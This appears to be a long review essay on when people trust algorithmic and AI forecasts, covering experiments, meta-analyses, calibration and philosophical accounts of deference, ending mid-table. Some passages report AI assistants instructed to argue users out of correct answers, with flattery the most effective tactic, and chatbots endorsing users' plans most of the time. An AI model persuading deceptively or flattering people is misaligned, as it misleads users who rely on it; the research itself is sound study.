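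People's faith in their own judgment can't fully explain algorithm aversion. In Dietvorst's last study, 354 people chose whether to bet on the model or on a stranger who had taken part in the first study. They were more willing to bet on the model than people choosing between it and themselves had been, but they were still less willing if they had seen it perform. So both differences between the experiments matter. People favour themselves over any adviser, and they lose some of their initial confidence in a model when they see that it is imperfect.

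That initial trust was based on the source, since people in Logg's experiments read at most a short description of the algorithm and saw none of its past results. People who watched the forecasts come in relied on that experience instead. A decision-maker who buys a forecasting system because of its reputation may therefore be disappointed in the first few months, even if it works as well as its makers promised. Telling the buyer beforehand how often the system will be wrong might prevent some of this disappointment, although Dietvorst and colleagues did not test that.

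People may not always judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. Logg and colleagues mention an experiment from the 1990s in which people preferred the advice of an "expert system", even after seeing it make mistakes. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested the point with modern AI. They recruited 900 people online and showed each of them 24 records, each listing eight successes or failures. Some participants learned that the records came from share-price predictions by language models such as ChatGPT, others from predictions by people, and others from rolls of dice. The records were otherwise identical. For each one, participants decided whether to count on the next result being a success.

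People were 61 percentage points more likely to rely on a human forecaster with a mostly successful record than on one with a mostly unsuccessful record. The difference was 56 points for AI and 30 for dice. The gap between humans and AI was too small to be reliable in a simple comparison, but it did appear in a more detailed statistical model. In that model, people who saw a poor record were slightly more willing to rely on the AI than on the human, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion.

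Participants then learned how many of their own decisions had been right, and chose a human or an AI forecaster for one last round. Herold and colleagues had arranged the task so that some people did well and others badly. Among those who had judged AI records, 65% stayed with AI after a good score and 47% after a bad one. Among those who had judged human records, 25% stayed with humans after a good score and 12% after a bad one. A bad score made people less likely to stay with either source, by a similar amount, and most people who had judged human records switched to AI whatever their score.

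This study differed from the 2015 experiment. Its participants weren't competing with the machine, and they saw the words "success" and "failure", whereas Dietvorst's participants could see that a model had placed a student at the 80th percentile when the student was really at the 40th. But people in 2025 also had much more experience of AI that makes mistakes, and perhaps no longer expected it to be nearly perfect.

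### Averaging hundreds of results

By 2025 there were enough experiments for three large reviews, which report the difference between people's reactions to AI and to humans as Cohen's *d*. This is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. A positive *d* here means people favoured AI. If *d* is −0.50, a randomly chosen reaction to a human will be more favourable than a randomly chosen reaction to AI about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if *d* is 0.

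Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies covered 93 kinds of decision, from diagnosing cancer to recommending clothes. They proposed that people consider whether AI is more capable than humans at the task and whether the task requires attention to the individual. They predicted that people would favour AI only where it seemed more capable and the matter seemed impersonal. In those cases, people had a modest preference for AI (*d* = 0.27), while in all the others they had a larger preference for humans (*d* = −0.50).

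In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large sets of data, but resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, because they want someone to see what is distinctive about their own case. The young woman whom Dawes overheard complaining about "mere numbers" seems to have had the same objection. By the same reasoning, a farmer would probably accept a machine's forecast of the monsoon more readily than a machine's prediction of whether she will repay a loan, because the monsoon forecast applies to her neighbours too.

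It is not very surprising that people don't prefer AI for tasks they think it does badly. The other half of this rule is more informative, because it means that people may reject a predictor they believe to be better. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* shows this in a version of the analysis that splits the tasks at the median rating. Where AI seemed capable, people preferred it for impersonal matters (*d* = 0.20) but preferred humans for personal ones (*d* = −0.36). Where AI did not seem capable, people preferred humans for both, and more strongly for impersonal matters.

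The rule is also a poor guide to any single situation. In the same analysis, the researchers expected 80% of new studies of capable AI and impersonal matters to find a *d* between −0.26 and 0.66, which implies that nearly three in ten would find a preference for humans. The reviewed articles date from 2000 to 2022, so they describe attitudes to AI before the public had used ChatGPT.

Zehnle and colleagues (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, reviewed two decades of experiments on consumers, with 440 results from 76,142 people. The average *d* was −0.21, a small preference for humans. Resistance to AI was stronger in transport and public safety than in business and management. It also declined over time, especially in experiments that asked how competent the AI was, and was close to zero in the most recent years. People may have become used to AI, or the AI that experimenters ask about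 may have improved. Researchers have also changed which products they study, so the trend doesn't show that individuals changed their minds.

The two reviews disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots provoked the most negative reactions. The reviews cover different studies and count different reactions, so both could be right about the studies they cover. A single average for "attitudes to AI" combines reactions to things as different as self-driving buses and sales forecasts.

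### Rating a prediction and acting on it

A third meta-analysis, reported in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people who only had to judge AI and human output rated the two about equally. People who had to decide whether to follow a recommendation generally preferred it to come from a human. For example, people rated a health plan made by AI just as highly, but were more likely to adopt one recommended by a human. The preference was weaker when the decision had little to do with them.

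Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern, with more appreciation of AI in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour. Asking people whether they would trust an AI forecast may therefore overstate how much they would rely on it. Yet Zehnle and colleagues found that the difference between how people responded to AI and to humans shrank as experiments became more realistic. The two findings are compatible if people in realistic experiments think more about the content of the advice and what they stand to lose, and less about who or what produced the advice.

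People are most open to machines when a task has little personal importance, such as guessing a stranger's weight. Logg's results therefore may not conflict with the preference for human advice in decisions, even though participants changed their own estimates and some could win money by doing so. Few experiments on forecasts have involved stakes as high as a farmer's choice of seed or a patient's operation.

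### Financial forecasts from analysts and AI

Investors can get forecasts from human analysts or from models, but they don't know the odds that a forecast is right, which economists call ambiguity. *Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity* describes a laboratory experiment on how people handle this ambiguity with human and machine-learning analysts. Participants with money at stake were more optimistic about the machine's accuracy than about the human's, and those who were more optimistic about the machine trusted it more. Their attitude to ambiguity itself was much the same for both kinds of analyst.

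But some people saw little difference between a forecaster with a good chance of being right and one with a middling chance, so a favourable opinion of the machine was less likely to lead them to trust it. People who knew more about finance were less sensitive to this difference, perhaps because they realised how hard it is to judge anyone's accuracy in that field.

In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) found less trust in AI when they used a realistic forecast. In their main experiment, they asked 1,800 American investors what return they expected over the next year from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The investors then read a short forecast of 5%, with wording from a market outlook by the bank Goldman Sachs. The text attributed the forecast to either Goldman's analysts, Goldman's analysts using advanced AI tools, or an advanced AI model.

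On average, investors moved a little over half of the way towards the forecast. Someone who had expected a return of 8.3%, the average among participants, would have lowered it to about 6.6%. Investors moved less when Goldman's analysts had used AI than when the analysts had worked alone. They also rated forecasts that involved AI as less credible, especially when they came from AI alone. In two follow-up experiments with 600 people each, Stradi and Verdickt replaced the unnamed model with ChatGPT, or revealed the source only after people had read the forecast, and people still found AI forecasts less credible. The differences were small, though, with forecasts from AI alone rated a little over a quarter of a point lower on a seven-point scale.

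The comparison between the analysts and the AI model isn't quite fair, because only the analysts had Goldman's famous name behind them. The comparison between analysts with and without AI avoids this problem, since both carried the bank's name. Investors may have worried that the analysts had handed over work they should have done themselves. Before the forecast, the same investors had said that AI was about as capable as Goldman's analysts but slightly less trustworthy, so they were not simply doubting its ability.

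Whether investors were wrong to be cautious depends on which AI they had in mind. NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* describes a machine-learning model that forecast company earnings growth 63% more accurately than the median analyst. For one-year share returns, its forecasts were between 26% and 35% more predictive than surveys of investors, finance chiefs and professional forecasters. But Lu, Campbell and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 versions of machine-learning models for forecasting earnings, and University of Georgia's *Can AI beat your analyst?* reports that whether a model beat the analysts depended heavily on how people built it. An investor who reads only that a forecast comes from "an advanced AI model" cannot know which version produced it.

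The forecast's source mattered less once investors had more information. Stradi and Verdickt later gave some of the investors further details, such as an estimate of company earnings or news that the forecast had fallen from 5% to 3%. These investors changed their expectations by about the same amount whether the original forecast had come from analysts, AI or both.

### Chatbots as advisers

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Each participant divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products, saw a recommendation from an AI system, and could then change the allocation. Participants received a bonus that depended on how their chosen investments performed. Half of them saw a recommendation for a risky portfolio and half saw one for a cautious portfolio. GPT models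 had produced both portfolios from the same information.

After the advice, 81% of people changed their allocation. Nearly all of them moved towards the recommendation, by about half the suggested amount. About 37% of the difference between the risky and cautious recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios, which suggests that people partly follow a chatbot's advice. That figure is close to the 39% average weight that Bailey and colleagues found for advice in general, but dividing up a pension is too different from estimating a single number for the match to mean much.

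Without a human adviser for comparison, such an experiment can't show algorithm aversion or appreciation, and Choi and colleagues don't claim that it does. These labels are easy to misapply. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the American public with a sample from West Point, the US Army's academy. In both groups, about 45% failed to follow an algorithm's advice when it was correct. The study counts this as algorithm aversion, though it acknowledges that some of them may have been confident in their first answer. People also reject plenty of correct advice from other people, so 45% could be a normal rate of rejection for advice from any source.

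Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, included human advisers. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and the rest made the decision without discussing it. The researchers promised to donate the amount the winner chose.

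People who talked to ChatGPT rated their adviser as far more rational and trustworthy than people who talked to a human did. The effect size for trustworthiness was *d* = 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen rating of the chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about three times in four. ChatGPT also wrote more, averaging 525 words per conversation compared with 65 for the human advisers, and gave more facts and reasons. It endorsed what the person was planning to do in 87% of its conversations, while human advisers did so in 47% of theirs.

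People planned to donate an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without talking to anyone, differences that could easily be chance. ChatGPT and the human advisers both suggested about £36 when they named an amount. Most people seem to have known roughly what they wanted to give, and their plans before the chat strongly predicted what they decided after it.

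We can learn little from this experiment about how people would treat a forecast, because there is no correct amount to donate. People deciding how much to give don't need to defer to an adviser who knows more facts, as they would if they were guessing next year's share prices. More than a third of the people who talked to a human adviser also didn't believe that it was human, though the main results were the same when these participants were excluded. The experiment does show that trust and reliance can differ greatly, since people could admire an adviser's reasoning and still do what they had intended to do.

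### What a label can tell a decision-maker

An experiment that changes only the label on a piece of advice can show that the source itself has an effect. But people also use the label to guess at things the experimenter hasn't told them. Someone who reads that "an algorithm" predicted a song's place in the charts may imagine a program that has analysed years of sales. In Logg's song experiment, the algorithm's prediction was just an average of other people's guesses, and in one later comparison the alternative was a single participant's estimate. People probably gave the algorithm's advice some of its extra weight because they imagined a better method, and that weight might disappear if they knew what the algorithm did.

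Identical advice also removes any difference in accuracy between the predictors, which should matter most in practice. If an algorithm and a person give the same number, preferring one of them can't be a good or bad decision in itself. Dietvorst's participants could make a mistake, because the model they rejected would have earned them more money.

*The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* reports an experiment on advice labelled as coming from a human expert, an algorithm or a human working with an algorithm. People expected the human and algorithm together to be the most accurate, but they didn't give that advice more weight. When the researchers stated how accurate each source was, people took more advice from all three and relied more on the more accurate sources, regardless of type.

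Publishing a track record may help people decide how much to trust a forecaster or a model, but they may not adjust their trust enough. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) in which people combined their own forecasts with an algorithm's. They changed the weight they gave the algorithm only slightly according to how informative it was compared with their own knowledge. A person who gives every adviser a weight of about 0.4 will rely too much on a poor model and too little on an excellent one, even if she has no prejudice for or against machines.

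## What makes people trust a particular machine prediction?

People trust some machine predictions more than others. An economist may accept a model's forecast of butter prices but reject its forecast of wheat prices, even though she can check neither. She probably judges them as she would a human's forecasts, by their source, her experience and her intuition. Researchers have tested how each of these affects reliance on models, as well as the effect of the model's accuracy, which ought to matter most.

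### Who stands behind the model

Ooge and Verbert (2021), in *Trust in Prediction Models*, interviewed four people who worked in food and farming and had experience of predictive modelling. Each explored a dashboard that forecast food prices in European countries five years ahead, without knowing how the model worked. One man accepted the forecast because he supposed its developers were competent. Another said he would find a forecast from "an official body like FAO or World Bank" (FAO is the UN's food agency) more reliable than one from a university, because many practitioners and scientists would have agreed on the official body's forecast. Three of the four wanted to know where the data came from.

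These questions are sensible because an official body has a reputation to lose and staff who may catch each other's mistakes, and no model can make up for bad data. But the forecasts came from a simple curve that Ooge and Verbert had fitted to past prices to illustrate the dashboard. They never meant it as a serious forecast, though the man who trusted the developers' competence relied on it.

Four interviews can show why people care about a forecast's source, but not how much a famous institution's name affects their trust. To measure that, researchers would have to put different institutions' names on the same model's forecast.

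There is better evidence that citing other sources can make people trust a prediction more. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers that Google's AI had written to nine questions. Some of the questions called for predictions, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. People trusted the answers more when they included reference links, and broken or invented links had the same effect as real ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree.

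Li and Aral also told some participants what share of other users had found an answer helpful. They chose the figure at random, from either 65% to 95% or 5% to 35%, so it was unrelated to the answer's quality, but people still trusted answers with low figures less. An endorsement is more useful when the person giving it has checked the answer. Two people interviewed for *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026) said they would have more confidence in AI output that experts or people they trusted had verified.

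### Whether it matches expectations

The four people in Ooge and Verbert's study talked most about whether the forecasts matched their expectations. One distrusted the first forecast because it showed prices rising more steeply than he expected, while another trusted it because prices usually do rise. Later, the dashboard showed two countries whose prices had moved closely together, but the forecast for one no longer followed the other. Two participants then lost much of their trust in the model. The other two thought of reasons the countries might differ and kept trusting it.

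Clinicians also tend to favour machine advice that agrees with their own judgement. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. They rated it more trustworthy, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI. When their first estimates were wrong, they gave more weight to AI advice that was wrong in a similar way than to advice that differed from theirs.

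People who trust only the predictions they expect lose most of the benefit of having a model. Suppose the farmer in Telangana thinks there is a 10% chance that the rains will be late, and she consults a model that is right 80% of the time. If it predicts that the rains will be on time, her confidence that they will be should rise from 90% to 97%, and she will sow when she would have sown anyway. If it predicts that they will be late, her estimate of the chance of late rain should rise to 31%, which could lead her to hold back some seed. She is more likely to dismiss this second prediction because it is surprising, even though it is the only one that could change what she does.

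She does have some reason to be suspicious. The rains still have a 69% chance of coming on time after the model predicts late rain, because late rain is rare and the model is sometimes wrong. The prediction may also be a sign that something is wrong with the model. Suppose she had thought the model was equally likely to be working or to be broken and no better than a coin toss. A working model would predict late rain 26% of the time and a broken one 50% of the time, so the chance that hers works falls from 50% to 34%. Her estimate of the chance of late rain should still rise from 10% to 17%, so she has reason to adjust it less than if she were sure the model worked, but not to ignore the prediction.

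Agreement over many cases is a better test of a model than agreement on one. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) explains why for yes-or-no questions. If you are right 70% of the time, an adviser is right 90% of the time, and your errors are independent, you will agree on 66% of questions (0.7 × 0.9 when you are both right, plus 0.3 × 0.1 when you are both wrong). If the adviser is right only 60% of the time, you will agree on 54%. You can learn something about an adviser from how often you agree, even if nobody tells you the answers. This doesn't work if you are only guessing, because you will agree with every adviser half the time. It also misleads you if you and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes.

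In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested whether people could recognise signs that a model had made an error. They asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, or to say which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. Participants saw real recommendations from image-recognition models, and half of the recommendations were wrong. Half of the wrong recommendations came with a warning sign, such as a dark or blurred photograph, or very low and almost equal probabilities for both animals.

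| Recommendation | Share rejected, animals | Share rejected, crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9% | 10% |
| Wrong, with no sign of trouble | 15% | 30% |
| Wrong, with a sign of trouble | 28% | 41% |

Participants' suspicions were therefore partly justified, and more so with crowds, which they were better at judging without help. But they followed most of the wrong recommendations, including those with a visible sign of trouble. Wrong recommendations lowered their accuracy by about 36 percentage points on both tasks, compared with having no recommendation.

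### Explanations, real and random

Some early experiments found that an explanation could increase people's trust in a model even when it explained nothing. Many researchers had hoped that explanations would help people decide when to trust a model. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without help, people were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a simple model was right 87% of the time.

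Some participants saw the model's prediction for each review, with the ten words that had most influenced the model highlighted in the text. They followed the prediction 79% of the time. Others saw the prediction with ten random words highlighted and followed it 73% of the time, still significantly more often than people who saw the prediction without highlighting. Following the model was usually the right choice because it was much more accurate than the participants, but random highlighting would presumably have made people more likely to follow a bad model too.

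Suresh and colleagues offered participants short, accurate videos about the model's training data, its design, its test performance, and the probabilities or crowd sizes it had calculated for the case in question. Participants who watched any of the four kinds were more likely to follow wrong recommendations that showed no sign of being wrong. Some of them had chosen which videos to watch, so they may already have been more inclined to trust the model. But people who had to watch all the videos also followed recommendations about crowds 8 percentage points more often than people who saw no videos.

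After watching the video about the model's calculations, participants who knew more mathematics tended to reject more of the suspicious animal recommendations, while those who knew less tended to reject fewer. Most of these differences were too small to be reliable, but they make sense, because people have to know what two low and nearly equal probabilities mean to treat them as a warning.

Language models can now explain their answers in ordinary prose, but these explanations don't necessarily help people judge whether the answers are right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy to about 50%. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76%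 of the time, so they could probably have done much better by copying its answers.

An explanation can help if it gives people something to check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%. But people don't always check. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI less tended to rely more on the underlying evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

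An AI's explanation is harder to check when it supports a forecast. If an AI predicts a recession because a central bank raised interest rates last month, a reader can confirm the increase but not that it will cause a recession. A well-sourced explanation may therefore make a forecast look more certain than the evidence justifies.

### Fluent wording and displayed certainty

Language models can write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, and this can sway readers just as a human adviser's confidence can. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that they can present invented facts in the same assured style as true ones, with citations and a clear structure. A human expert may hesitate when unsure, but readers can't count on a model's writing to show similar hesitation.

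*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates how often people rely on wrong answers that a model has worded confidently. It multiplies how often the model gives such answers by how often people rely on confidently worded answers. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o, averaged across several languages, and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Both models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. By the same calculation, a model that expressed doubt about its weaker answers would mislead fewer people even if it made as many errors.

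Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how much more persuasive an AI assistant is when it holds a conversation than when it only states its answer. In one experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. An AI assistant then argued against the correct answer that each student had been most confident about. After a text conversation of up to five minutes, 42% of students switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message giving the assistant's answer. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

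Experiments have found conflicting effects of showing people how certain a system is about its prediction. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) asked 95 people to estimate apartment rents, then showed them a model's estimate. Some also saw a graph of the probability the model assigned to each possible rent. Those who saw the graph gave final estimates closer to the model's than those who didn't, even when the graph was very wide, or had two peaks and almost no probability at the model's estimate. The differences between the groups were only marginally significant.

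Li and Aral found the opposite in their much larger experiment. They highlighted text in orange where the AI was uncertain and, for some participants, in green where it was confident. Both versions made people trust the answers less than plain text did, and the orange-only version lowered trust more. Perhaps the orange text looked like a warning, while McGrath's graphs made the model look more rigorous, especially as nearly all of his participants knew some probability theory. The two experiments also measured trust differently. Li and Aral asked people how credible an answer was, while McGrath and colleagues measured how close people's estimates came to the model's.

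Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in their own decisions shifted towards the confidence an AI displayed, and that this could continue after the AI was no longer involved. The effect was weaker when people learned straight away whether each decision was correct. The shift is a problem for people who plan to rely on a model only when they feel unsure, because an overconfident model may make them feel sure too often.

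### Telling people how accurate a model is

People seem to find it hard to use figures for how often a model is right. Lai and Tan told some participants that the model for detecting fake reviews was 50% accurate, no better than tossing a coin. These participants followed it more often than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. When Lai and Tan added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", the extra trust disappeared. In the study by Suresh and colleagues, the models' accuracy in tests ranged from 72% to 93% depending on the task, but people who watched the videos about performance did not trust the better models more.

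Seeing how predictions turn out affects people's trust more than explanations do. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared these effects in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw a prediction from a model that had been right about 79% of the time in tests, and could revise their estimates.

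Some participants also saw a chart of the facts that mattered most to the model, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each revised estimate whether the couple had matched. Learning the outcomes raised the weight people gave the model's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by at most about half as much, and not reliably.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people became less willing to use a model after seeing its results. The findings may differ because of how accurate the models looked. Dietvorst's model predicted a student's exact percentile and was nearly always visibly wrong, while a model that predicts whether a couple will match looks right most of the time. Ahn's participants could also adjust their estimates little by little, instead of having to choose between the model's estimate and their own.

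The extra reliance improved accuracy less than one might expect. Learning the outcomes reduced people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by a smaller, unreliable amount in the second. Ahn and colleagues noticed that people who saw outcomes reacted more extremely to the advice. The share of answers that went beyond the model's prediction, such as a change from 40% to 80% after a prediction of 60%, rose from 8% to 21%. The share that moved away from the prediction rose from 3% to 7%.

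Ahn and colleagues blame the disappointing accuracy both on people moving past the model's prediction and on people moving away from it. But their analysis shows that errors kept falling until people had moved about twice as far as the model's prediction, so going a little beyond it helped on average. Moving away clearly did harm. People also gave the model less weight right after its advice had made one of their answers worse, and their next answers tended to be less accurate. They treated one failure as evidence about the next couple, although a model that is right 79% of the time will regularly be wrong.

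Jones and colleagues found that people could hardly judge a language model's reliability unless someone told them the right answers. Each student discussed four questions with an assistant that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one, and then a fifth question on which it disagreed with the student. In the first two experiments, the student had been unsure about the fifth question. With feedback after every question, 95% of students accepted the fifth answer from an assistant that had always been right, and 61% from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

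The students therefore trusted the assistant highly at first and lost that trust only when they learned that it had misled them. Their own knowledge gave them some protection against false arguments. On the first question they discussed, which was always one they had felt confident about, the assistant changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. On questions they had been unsure about, they resisted false arguments no better than true ones.

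Feedback also had a drawback in the experiment where the assistant ended by arguing against a correct answer that students felt sure of.

| Assistant's first four answers | Students who switched to the wrong answer, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who had seen the assistant get four questions right were the easiest to mislead on the fifth. It was reasonable to trust it more after four correct answers, but that is a short record, and the researchers had instructed the assistant to deceive. A forecasting model is unlikely to change its behaviour so suddenly, though it may fail when conditions change. People who use forecasts also wait much longer for feedback. The students got it within minutes, while a farmer learns only once a year whether a monsoon forecast was right.

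### Calibrating the numbers

Developers can also calibrate a model's probabilities, adjusting them to match how often the predicted events happen, without changing how the model works. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would act more on calibrated predictions. They trained one neural network to predict rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. Both were overconfident, as such models often are. If it rains on only 70% of the days when a model gives a 90% chance of rain, a calibrated version will show 70% on those days.

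This correction reduced the average gap between the stated probabilities and what actually happened from 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain, and from 6 to less than 1 for loans. The models' yes-or-no predictions were still right about 80% of the time.

In the rain experiment, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity. On each of 20 days, they saw a chance of rain, rated how likely they were to cancel, learned whether it had rained, and rated their trust in the system. In the other experiment, 175 people played loan officers and could earn small bonuses for good decisions. Nizri and colleagues found that calibration alone barely changed how closely people's actions followed the predictions, with a very slight increase for rain and a very slight decrease for loans.

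Nizri and colleagues also tried adjusting the probabilities to allow for how people perceive them. According to prospect theory, which Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky developed, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for the perceived size of a probability *p* is

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ describes how strong the distortion is. With γ at 0.71, a value that earlier researchers had estimated for Americans, a stated probability of 90% feels like 79%, 50% feels like 46%, and 10% feels like 17%. The correction applies the formula in reverse. If the real chance of rain is 79%, the system shows about 90%, so that it will feel like 79%.

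In both experiments, people's actions followed the predictions most closely when the system was calibrated and then corrected in this way, although for loans the difference from a version that was corrected but not calibrated was not reliable. Yet people said they trusted all the genuine versions about equally. They gave the lowest ratings to a version whose predictions were unrelated to the outcomes, so they were paying some attention to accuracy. But 20 outcomes are too few to reveal a calibration error of 9 points, because chance alone can easily change the share of rainy days by 10 points.

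It is less clear whether the correction led to better decisions. Nizri and colleagues reported how closely actions followed predictions, but did not compare how often people cancelled on the right days or how much they earned from loans. The corrected figures are also no longer calibrated, since it rains on only 79% of the days when the system shows 90%. A family deciding whether to move a wedding indoors might still be better off with the exaggerated figure, but an insurer that used it to price rain insurance would charge too much. Anyone who compared the forecasts with the weather would conclude that the forecaster was overconfident.

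## When is it rational to act on a prediction you cannot check?

A farmer who cannot check a forecast can still ask whether acting on it would serve her better, on average, than acting on her own opinion. Philosophers study this as a question about deference, which means letting someone else's probabilities guide or replace your own. Computer scientists approach it through calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and how often the events happen. Both have proved theorems about when trusting a forecast is beneficial, but real forecasts only partly meet the theorems' conditions.

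### Copying the expert's probability

Philosophers call the simplest rule for deferring to an expert Reflection. When you learn that the expert's probability for an event is t, you make t your own probability:

P(rain | the expert's probability of rain is t) = t

Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, gives the example of a weather app that shows, to your surprise, a 30% chance of a hurricane hitting London on Thursday. Under Reflection, you adopt 30% as your own estimate. The orthodox alternative is to treat the app's figure as evidence and update your own estimate with Bayes's rule. You would then need to know how likely the app was to show exactly 30% if a hurricane was coming, and how likely if it wasn't. Hardly anyone has an opinion about that, and Roussos doubts that a layperson's guesses about hurricanes should count for much anyway. Copying the number is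 crude, but people can do it, and Roussos expects it to improve on what they thought before.

You can't fully follow Reflection when an expert might be unsure of their own reliability. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such experts modest in *Deference Done Better*. Suppose that two research stations, North and South, forecast the monsoon. The expert is whichever station has the better model, but you don't know which one that is. North's staff are only 70% confident that their model is better. Now suppose you learn that the expert's opinions are the ones held at North. You can then be certain that North is the expert. But Reflection requires you to copy all of North's opinions, including the staff's 70% confidence that North is the expert, and you can't be both 100% and 70% confident of the same thing.

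Under the usual repair, New Reflection, you adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. North's staff would then be as certain as you are that North has the better model, and the contradiction disappears. But Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. Suppose you think the two stations are equally likely to have the better model, and you know that the staff of whichever station has it think there is only a 20% chance that they do. Either station's staff would become certain if they learned which station has it, and so would you, so you satisfy New Reflection. Yet if you let the expert bet for you on which station has the better model, the expert would bet on the wrong one every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

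### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues define deference by decisions instead. You defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would be at least as happy to use her probabilities as your own, while keeping your own goals. Modest experts can pass this test. If you are 50% confident that North has the better model and 50% that South does, you might still know that North would be 90% confident of having it if it did, and that South would be 80% confident if it did. Whichever has the better model would then be closer to the truth than you are, and you could safely let it bet for you.

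This preference turns out to be equivalent to a rule about estimates, which Dorst and colleagues call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E(X | F(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

where E is your expectation and F is the expert's. Suppose X is the rainfall in June. If all you learn is that the expert expects at least 150 millimetres, you should then expect at least 150 millimetres yourself. The rule also covers events, because you can let X be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and then the expectation of X is just the probability of rain. The "at least" is what leaves room for modesty. A modest expert might change her estimate on learning that the expert's estimate is high, but she would have reason only to raise it.

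To see why the two ideas go together, suppose you break the rule. After learning that the expert expects a crop to earn at least 100, you still expect it to earn only 90. Suppose also that her estimate is never between 95 and 100. Someone now offers you a choice between the crop and a certain 95. The expert would choose the crop exactly when her estimate was at least 100, and in those cases you expect it to earn 90, so you would rather take the 95 yourself than let her decide. Dorst and colleagues also prove the converse, that if you follow the rule for every quantity, there is no decision you would want to keep from her.

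The rule has to cover every quantity because a version that covers only events allows bad delegation. With a computer's help, the team found a case with three possible situations, to which you give probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. You would follow the expert's lead on the probability of any event. But you would expect to lose 0.26 on a bet that wins 29 in the first situation, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The expert will take that bet whatever her opinions turn out to be, because she will expect to gain at least 0.3.

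Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A better Brier score alone is not enough, because a forecaster can be more accurate than you overall and still be the wrong person to make a particular decision. One of the paper's examples, adapted here to weather, shows this. Suppose it rains on 40% of days and you know nothing else, so you always give a 40% chance of rain and get a Brier score of 0.24. A forecaster gives 90% on half of the days, and it rains on 80% of them. On the other half she gives 40%, and it never rains. Her score is 0.165, which is better than yours. But if someone offers a bet that wins 15 if it rains and loses 85 if it doesn't, you would refuse it, while she would accept it on all her 90% days and lose 5 each time on average.

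### Delegating without copying

Most experts deserve deference only on some subjects. You might let a weather forecaster decide whether you need an umbrella, but not whether to throw out last week's bananas. When you defer to an expert on only one subject, Total Trust can be a weaker requirement than Reflection, even if the expert has no self-doubt.

Suppose Alice forecasts rain and only ever gives one of four probabilities. From what you know of her, you expect her next 100 forecasts to turn out like this:

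| Alice's forecast | Number of days | Days with rain | Your probability after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 25% | 52 | 13 | 25% |
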